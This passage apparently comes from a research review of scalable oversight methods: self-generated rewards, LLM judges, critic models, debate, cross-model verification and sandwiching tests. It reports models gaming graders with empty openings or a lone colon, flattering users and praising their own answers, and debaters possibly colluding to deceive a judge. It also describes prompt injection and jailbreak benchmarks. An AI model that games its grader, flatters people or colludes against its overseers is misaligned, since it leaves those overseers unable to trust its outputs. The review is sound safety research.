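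*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the pretraining data. The Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed about the same or made small, unstable gains, and with reversed rewards its performance quickly collapsed. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach much mathematics, but results from one kind of arithmetic problem can't establish that contamination explains all the gains on other tests.

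The measured improvement also depends on the choice of baseline. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the scores of Qwen's mathematics models depend heavily on the format of the prompt. If the original model scores badly because the format is unfamiliar, almost any training that makes it produce readable answers will look like progress.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves open whether contamination or clipping explains the gains, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It cites work that found the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal. That work also reported gains on models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to how capable the model already was.

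*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure how much training can improve a model without any information about correctness. Improvement is possible because, if the model can already produce useful behaviour, some random updates may happen to reinforce it. The same measurement would be a useful control for agreement rewards, since a 20-point gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence for a method if random rewards produce a 21-point gain.

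Majority votes contain more information than random rewards. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers, while updates from a random reward were unrelated to them. Still, much of the evidence for agreement rewards comes from Qwen models and old mathematics tests, where gains are easiest to obtain. Rahman and colleagues found that the majority vote worked only for a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, which is another reason for caution.

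### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

He and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on checking. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A player asked to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 might try (9 × 3) − 5, which equals 22, before finding 9 + (3 × 5). Anyone can check a finished expression by doing the arithmetic.

In self-verification, the model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether the solution was correct. Its verdict served as the reward. The researchers compared this with a confidence reward and with a reward from a program that checked the arithmetic. They trained Qwen base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Both models became much more accurate with self-verification than with the confidence reward. At around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the models began to produce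 solutions that exploited the verifier's mistakes. The verdicts later recovered, and true accuracy rose throughout.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model itself. Only the arithmetic program was a truly external check. The smaller base model succeeded with just one of two verifier prompts, while a version fine-tuned to follow instructions succeeded with both and rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80%. The experiment suggests that a model can supervise itself on a task where checking is very easy. It provides little evidence about tasks where a model would judge its own solution by the same mistaken reasoning that produced it.

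### Do the remedies prevent collapse?

Most of the remedies researchers proposed in 2026 try to stop popular wrong answers from dominating. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) have the model vote twice. After the first vote, they temporarily adjust a copy of the model to make its most probable tokens less likely, then sample from that copy for the second vote. If an answer's shares of the two votes are a and b, its score is their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), and the highest score wins. A wrong answer that falls from 50% to 10% scores 0.17, so it loses to a right answer that goes from 35% to 30% and scores 0.32.

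This helps if correct answers survive the adjustment better than wrong ones, which may not be true of a wrong answer the model strongly favors. Across eight tests, the method beat the ordinary majority vote by 3.6 points on a small Llama model and by about one point or less on two Qwen models. Du and colleagues trained for only two passes through the data, and the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about four. Du and colleagues' experiment was therefore probably too short to show whether two votes prevent collapse.

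Lin and colleagues detect when a vote settles by tracking the flip rate, which is how often the most common answer to a question has changed in recent steps. A high flip rate means that no answer has a stable lead. The method then reduces the reward and gives a little credit to popular minority answers. If the vote on such a question later settles, the method often skips the question in case the most common answer is wrong.

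On the Llama model, this reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Its average accuracy over four tests rose from 24.1% to 29.2%, and the two Qwen models improved by 2 to 3 points. However, the flip rate does not show whether the answer a vote settles on is correct.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it wins the vote by a clear margin, and penalizes answers that look unlikely when the votes are scattered. Stricter voting doesn't always help, though. In tests by Tang and colleagues, this method scored below the ordinary majority vote in mathematics, by about 3 points on their Qwen model and 5 on their Llama model, but did much better on general reasoning with Llama.

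Tang and colleagues' own method keeps the vote but changes how much each answer counts. It compares the activations behind a group of answers, gives more weight to groups whose activations vary in an organized way, and favours answers whose activations resemble those of the others. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 2.9 points on Qwen and 2.4 on Llama compared with the majority vote, and it also improved the results of three confidence rewards. But similar activations are another form of agreement, so a mistake the model makes in the same way every time could still score well. The main experiments also don't test prolonged training.

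Ding tried to remove the shared preference directly by adding a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across each batch. In the simulations, this prevented collapse, and accuracy stayed at the level that sharpening alone would give. In the small Transformer, the bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned a different rule, unrelated to the task, that split the answers evenly. A developer who monitored only the variety of answers would have missed this failure.

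Remedies that use only the model's own outputs have reduced the damage in short runs, but none of these studies shows that a language model can train indefinitely without collapsing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to correct the vote, so a wrong answer can lose even if the model strongly prefers it. This addresses the cause more directly, but only for questions that a tool can check.

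## Models as judges, critics and debaters

Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes nearly every time, and tools such as proof checkers cover only some subjects. Developers therefore also use language models to assess answers. In some training methods, nobody reviews the model's grades. In others, a model only points out flaws, and a person or another model decides what to do about them. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner.

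### Training on a model's grades

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The team, at Anthropic, wrote a short list of principles and used it as follows:

1. A model that was already helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model criticized its own answer in light of one of the principles and then rewrote it, usually several times.
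3. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model read them alongside a principle and gave a probability that each was the better one.
5. The researchers trained a reward model on these probabilities and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

People convey their intentions through the principles, the prompts and the helpfulness comparisons. Nobody checks the individual harmlessness labels, so if the feedback model applies a narrower definition of "harmful" than the researchers intended, the labels will all be biased in the same direction. Crowdworkers still judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But when the researchers trained it for too long, it became preachy and told many users that they were "valid,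 valued, and cared for", presumably because the reward model scored such phrases highly.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to both write answers and judge them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the improved model wrote and scored the answers for the next round. At the start, people supplied a few thousand example answers, some examples of scoring, and the wording of the five-point scale. Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and some of the gain may reflect a bias toward long answers in the language model that judged the test.

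Rubrics break the grade into parts. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and 2 for plain language. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of points earned, so an answer that meets the first and third gets 0.7. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the criteria from reference answers, and models trained with these rubrics did better on medical questions than models trained on a single overall score.

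A rubric puts more of the developers' intent in writing, and people can read its criteria more easily than a reward model's parameters. But it covers only what its author thought of. If a criterion gives points for mentioning a blood clot in the lung, an answer can earn them by including it in a list of thirty possible diagnoses.

### Biased graders

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review evidence that language models used as judges agree well with human preferences overall, but also favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to change how well the models recognized their own writing. Those that recognized it best also favoured it most.

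A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known answers. Strong models preferred their own answers more than weak models did, and this preference was mostly justified. But strong models were also more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Models did this less when they wrote out long reasoning before giving a verdict. These findings are a problem for self-rewarding training, because models judge their own wrong answers least accurately.

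During training, a model can also learn to write answers that fool its grader. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which a model stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The grader marked many of these correct even though it had a reference answer. Other graders made the same mistake, sometimes accepting a single colon as a correct answer. Models trained with rubrics have learned subtler tricks. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that their models had learned to flatter the user and praise their own answers, and added a rule against both.

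Developers can patch such tricks once they notice them, but a fluent argument with a wrong premise is harder to notice than a colon in place of a proof. A grader's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable it will be in training, because training pushes the model toward the cases the grader gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues would count a grader's verdict as evidence only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit whatever the other model does, and no current grader has such a limit.

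### Critics that help people find flaws

A critic model points out flaws and leaves the verdict to someone else, who can check each criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but even they seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques left out.

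OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to computer code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had just found it, so that the team had known bugs for training and testing the critic. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

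CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. False alarms become a bigger problem as bugs become rarer. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of the programs are faulty, four out of five flags are correct. If only one in ten is faulty, 100 programs produce 8 correct flags and 18 false ones. A reviewer who learns to ignore the flags will then miss the real bugs too.

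Help from a model can also make people worse judges. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A critic is probably safer than an explainer, because it directs attention to possible faults. But it doesn't help with flaws it misses, and a report that lists no faults may make a reviewer overconfident.

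### A weak critic for a strong model

Critiques can also go straight to the model that wrote the answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a supervisor too weak to label an answer may still give useful feedback on it, such as noting that the reasoning skips a case. The strong model can then use its own knowledge to fix the problem.

They first tested this without any training. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family criticized the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In the last three rows, Phi-4 used the same critique to revise all 16 of its answers to a question. The researchers looked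 for a "helpful" critique, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a "harmful" critique, which had done the reverse.

| What Phi-4 received before revising | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no revision) | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One helpful critique | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random critique | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One harmful critique | 83.3% | 88.0% |

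On the science questions, the benefit depended on the quality of the critique, as the researchers concluded. On IFEval, about 10 of the 13 points gained remained even when the critiques were harmful, so most of the improvement there seems to come from having a second try rather than from the critique. The comparison doesn't include a revision without any critique, which would have tested this.

Revising also takes more computation, since the strong model has to write each answer twice. Eight revised answers therefore require as many strong-model answers as 16 unrevised ones. In that comparison, revision still scores higher on GPQA Diamond (86.4% to 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%), but slightly lower on 60 competition mathematics problems (85.0% to 86.7%), where the team used two Qwen3 models.

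The researchers then trained the strong model to do without the critic:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticizes each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the question, the critique and the original answer. At every token of that answer, it gives probabilities for what should come next.
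5. The strong model, without the critique, learns to match those probabilities.
6. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle starts again.

The loss in step 5 is the sum, over all tokens of the answer, of

KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v without the critique, and q(v) is the probability it gives with the critique. Suppose the answer has reached a point where the model can either continue or go back to check a case, and the critique raises its probability of checking from 20% to 60%. The KL there is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.33, using natural logarithms. Training lowers this by making the model more likely to check even when nobody has criticized it. The model therefore gets guidance at every token, where a reward for the final answer would give it one number.

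With Phi-4, average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed near that level. In science, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model criticized a 4-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, but fell to 39.3% after ten. The test had only 121 questions, so the peak gain is about five questions, and finding the peak required knowing the answers.

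Step 3 also requires an answer key, because the filter keeps only critiques that led to correct answers. Jin and colleagues nevertheless present the method as suitable where reliable labels may be unavailable. A developer with the same key could reward correct answers directly, and the study doesn't compare the two approaches. The experiments without training are better evidence that a weak model can help a stronger one, because they used the key only for scoring.

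### Why debate might favour the truth

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that models criticize each other in front of a judge. In the basic set-up described in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a human judge answers a question with two options. Two models each argue for a different option, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

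Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to look at only one. The honest debater asks the other for subtotals of the first 512 and the last 512. Since the dishonest debater's total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the honest debater picks it. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, and the judge can settle the dispute by reading it, without adding up any receipts.

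The 2018 paper generalizes this with an analogy to the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle only questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs, a class called NP. If two debaters always argue as well as possible, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be far larger and includes determining who wins many complex board games. The result also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the final small question.

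### How accurate judges are

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge questions it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people play all the roles. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancies came from consultants obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

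In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and show the judges verified quotations. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76% with debate and 48% without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

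These judges, however, could have understood the text if they had been able to read it. A judge can understand a passage quoted from a story but may be unable to follow one quoted from a proof. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested these cases separately. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, and it beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read a text. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These much less encouraging results are more relevant to overseeing superhuman models.

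Few researchers have trained models to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, and a model judge's accuracy on reading questions rose by about 4 points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed brought no such improvement. This fits the finding that training for human approval can teach a model to mislead people, and suggests that an opponent removes at least part of the incentive to mislead.

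In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li improved a weak model's labels by having it read a debate between two copies of a strong model before labelling each question. Strong students trained on these labels did better on OpenAI's language tasks than students trained on ordinary weak labels. The questions had known answers and were within the debaters' ability, so the result doesn't address the main objection to debate.

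### Obfuscated arguments

The receipts example works because the honest debater knows every subtotal. When the honest debater doesn't know every step, a dishonest debater can give a long argument in which some step is wrong but neither side can tell which, as Barnes and Christiano (2020) described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes that nobody knows. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take too long. He therefore can't answer when the judge asks which range Alice is wrong about.

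The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same thing if the number were prime. Here the judge could also run the quick test, but a question about economic policy or a new drug has no such test. Alice needs no special ability to build her argument. If debates reward arguments like hers, training could produce debaters who win by making arguments whose flaws their opponents can't locate.

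Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice doesn't know where her own argument fails, she can't easily find a bad estimate to attack. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without far more computation than the opponent.

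One condition is stability, which means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The argument about the prime number is not stable. If Bob gives each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, and the chances are independent, the number has about a 37% chance of being prime. If he gives each range a 99.99% chance instead, the chance that the number is prime rises to about 90%. No one could tell which estimate was better for any given range, yet the conclusion depends on it. The new rules therefore help with arguments supported by several independent lines of evidence, but not with long arguments in which every step has to be correct.

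In a comment on the theory, Irving lists two further requirements, compactness and "A-provability", which means that Alice knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without A-provability, he explains, one could rewrite almost any problem in a form with plenty of redundant evidence, so that it counts as stable only formally. He also says that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, which would mean that the good results with human and model judges don't show that obfuscation is rare. He wants more studies with human participants and data sets designed to expose the problem.

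### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a person questions a single model about a fixed claim and counts only checks that have a known chance of failing if the claim is false. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence.

One example is multiplying two large tables of numbers. Instead of redoing the model's multiplication, a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes much less work. If the model's product is wrong, the two results will differ at least half the time. If the person does the arithmetic correctly, the chance that a wrong product passes five such checks, each with a new random list, is at most 1/2⁵, or about 3%.

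More rounds of checking catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 97% of rounds, a true claim passes all five rounds of a review about 86% of the time, but passes all twenty rounds of a longer one only 54% of the time. A person's mistakes therefore limit how long a useful review can be. The researchers prove versions of both guarantees that hold even when the questions depend on earlier answers.

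Such guarantees require checks that often catch errors. In another example, a conference organizer checks a schedule against a randomly chosen requirement, such as whether a speaker is free. If the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, each check has a 5% chance of finding the conflict, so the organizer needs 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting the flawed schedule below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker. Random checks would work even less well on Alice's argument about the prime number, because even if a range could be checked, a randomly chosen one would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing her.

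The researchers also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about its answers to hard academic problems. Answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the other model to defend. The protocol's guarantees didn't apply here, because nobody knows how likely such questioning is to expose a wrong answer.

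### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. gustaf's transcript shows that they began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about current institutions and "their close neighbors", so he doesn't expect modest reforms to be enough either. Next they talked about how Irving's organization, Resolution, hopes to make a difference, and then they discussed scalable oversight in depth.

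In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky warns that models learn their raters' systematic errors. He also argues that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code well enough to coordinate. Two debaters could then act as a single system with its own aims, and the judge would hear only arguments that suited them both.

Irving's research program treats the judge's limits as a problem that better rules can reduce. In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater has a reason to break any agreement to deceive the judge. This incentive affects behaviour only if a debater tries breaking the agreement during training. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a summary, co-written by Irving, of work by the UK AI Security Institute. They say that debate gives models the right training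 objective if it is combined with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

Most of this list remains unfinished, which supports some of Yudkowsky's pessimism about how much has to go right. But his argument about coordination concerns systems far more capable than the debaters in any experiment, and it doesn't establish when models would be able to coordinate that way. If that happens late enough, debate could still help people supervise the models that do much of the research on later ones. Existing experiments can't settle this, because their debaters couldn't coordinate in this way and their judges weren't hopelessly outmatched.

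### When models make the same mistakes

Grading, critique and debate all depend on a second model detecting the first model's mistakes. As with human labellers, agreement between two models is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' errors are in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For models that each pick one answer, it amounts to

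similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and they would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so we would expect them to agree on about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71.

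Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' capability, so self-preference extends to similar models. In weak-to-strong training, student models gained more when their supervisors' knowledge differed from their own. The most worrying finding was that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, developers will find it harder to get useful checks from other models as they come to depend on them.

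Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well a second model can detect errors without knowing the answers. One model writes an answer, and a verifier reads it and reports the probability it would have given to each token. Their main score is the verifier's surprise:

surprise = exp(−average of log p(token))

The surprise is about 1.1 if the verifier gives both tokens of a two-token answer a probability of 90%, and about 33 if it gives one token 90% and the other 0.1%. When one model confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, the verifier gave that year a low probability. A second score uses the verifier's uncertainty at each token position, regardless of which token the answer contains there.

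The researchers tried seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would give 50%. It covers pairs where the verifier was at least 5 points more accurate than the model it checked.

| Score | MMLU (exam questions) | TriviaQA with source text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
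|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's surprise | 75% | 68% | 76% | 62% |
| Verifier's uncertainty | 63% | 76% | 74% | 62% |
| Asking the verifier if the answer is right | 52% | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| Comparing it with the verifier's own answer | 76% | 78% | 79% | 90% |

Across all pairs, the verifier's surprise did clearly better than the first model's own uncertainty on exam questions (73% to 60%) and slightly better in mathematics (62% to 58%). On trivia without source text, the first model's uncertainty was the best guide, at 78%. Asking these small verifiers directly for a verdict was nearly useless on three of the four tests, though a larger model or one trained to judge might do better. In mathematics, having the verifier solve the problem itself worked far better than any other method, but this takes much more computation and requires a verifier that can solve the problem.

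On exam questions, a verifier only slightly more capable than the model it checked spotted errors at least as well as a more capable one. Gorbett and Jana conclude that different training matters more there than greater ability. Their best pair, which reached 90%, had two models of the same size from different families, OLMo and Qwen. But the Qwen verifier was 15 points more accurate on the test, so the two were not equally capable. On trivia questions with source text, more capable verifiers did better, perhaps because a verifier needs knowledge that the first model lacks.

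The verifier's surprise did not signal errors that both models made. On one set of exam questions, its average surprise was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right, but there was no such rise when both were wrong. On trivia, where Mistral's and Qwen's accuracy differed by one point, the verifier's surprise did worse than guessing, at 42%, while Mistral's own uncertainty reached 85%.

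In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. In oversight of superhuman models, the verifier would be the less accurate of the two, and it may assign a low probability to a correct answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Until someone tests that case, disagreement between the two models gives a developer reason to look more closely, but not to believe the verifier.

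## Testing a method when no answer key exists

Nearly all the evidence for weak supervision and self-generated feedback comes from tasks with known answers. Researchers need those answers to calculate the performance gap recovered, to score the judge in a debate, or to notice when a model's accuracy starts to fall. But developers want these methods for tasks where nobody knows the answers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that oversight methods are hard to validate because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that require such methods.

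A developer who uses such a method on a real task is therefore making an inference: it worked on the test tasks, so it will work here too. The inference rests on four assumptions:

1. The test tasks resemble the real task in the ways that made the method work.
2. The small models or non-experts who supervised the tests make the same kinds of mistakes as the people who will supervise the real task.
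3. The model is trying to answer well, both in the tests and afterwards.
4. Nobody used the hidden answers to tune the method.

### Do results carry over?

Two tests of the same behaviour can reward different things. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents search for training methods that fix known faults in small models. One fault was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. When the researchers scored the agents on a single benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

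The same thing happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Three teams of agents each worked on one benchmark, and their winning methods barely changed scores on the others, on average. This is partly because a model can score well on a benchmark made of harmful requests by refusing everything. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods they kept.

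If success doesn't carry over between two benchmarks for the same fault, we have little reason to expect it to carry over from school mathematics to ten-year forecasts. A relabelling method that worked on small models produced no clear gain in Anthropic's production training, and consistency methods lost accuracy once researchers added a distracting pattern. But when Chen and colleagues scored their agents on three to five varied benchmarks at once, the winning methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Success on varied tests is therefore better evidence that a method will work on new tasks, although all of these benchmarks had answers.

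The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes can matter as much as its accuracy. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, nearly all the student's improvement disappeared when the student could easily predict the supervisor's answers. Strong models may also be able to predict human mistakes easily, so tests with human supervisors are more informative than tests with small models as supervisors. They are also slower and more expensive.

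Hidden answers can influence a method without anyone training on them. OpenAI's team measured true accuracy to find the best moment to stop training, and the TruthfulQA constraints in the coherence study came from the answer key. Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts also uses the answers. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' best results have this bias, since each is the best of roughly 150. Testing the chosen method once on a fresh test set would remove it.

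### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report on latent knowledge, proposed a test called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, and stop when they feel confident enough. The experts then grade the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors would check how well they had done.

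The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman model. Researchers can repeat the exercise until they find a technique that works on the first attempt, because they will need one when there are no experts to correct them.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting freely with the assistant. Some were exam questions from MMLU. Others, from QuALITY, were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question. The researchers graded the answers with existing answer keys instead of experts.

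| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates, no five-minute limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants found some sensible ways to check the model. On exam questions, they asked it whether each option was true or false and restarted the conversation between options, which exposed inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. But they also became overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where the group's vote was as confident as the scale allowed, the vote was right only 81% of the time.

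Two features of the experiment probably made the results look better. The researchers left out one of the five participants on each task, because that person had done much better than the others without help and had also beaten the model. This kept the participants below the model's level, as sandwiching requires, but it made it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Real overseers couldn't learn this way, although participants' accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

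Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a less impressive explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation supports this. With four options, people who score 57.2% alone could know about 43% of the answers and guess the others. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they score

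0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

This is almost exactly what the participants achieved, and it doesn't require anyone to evaluate an argument. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on questions people can't answer as on those they can, which is probably optimistic. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below the actual result, so checking quotations may have helped there. Combining human and model knowledge will help less as models learn more of what people know.

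Recchia and colleagues also ran new experiments in which participants had little relevant knowledge and knew that the model was usually right. In the first, 192 people discussed questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched the model's answers online, and one group also received guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. These results are a serious problem for any plan that relies on people simply questioning a model, though the experiments tested only simple methods and not, for example, a full debate.

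Newer experiments use tasks that are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who can't fully specify a piece of software works with a model on a document describing what the software should do, and an expert judges how closely the document matches the user's intentions. But sandwiching always needs experts who can grade the result, so it can't test cases where the experts would be wrong too.

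### Planted errors

Researchers can make their own answer key by putting mistakes into finished work, as OpenAI's contractors did when they inserted bugs into programs to test CriticGPT. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. Together the 11 systems caught 93 errors, while the best one, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

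All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the best, but no system flagged this. Omissions are easier to overlook than wrong numbers because a reviewer who doesn't already expect a statement has nothing on the page to question.

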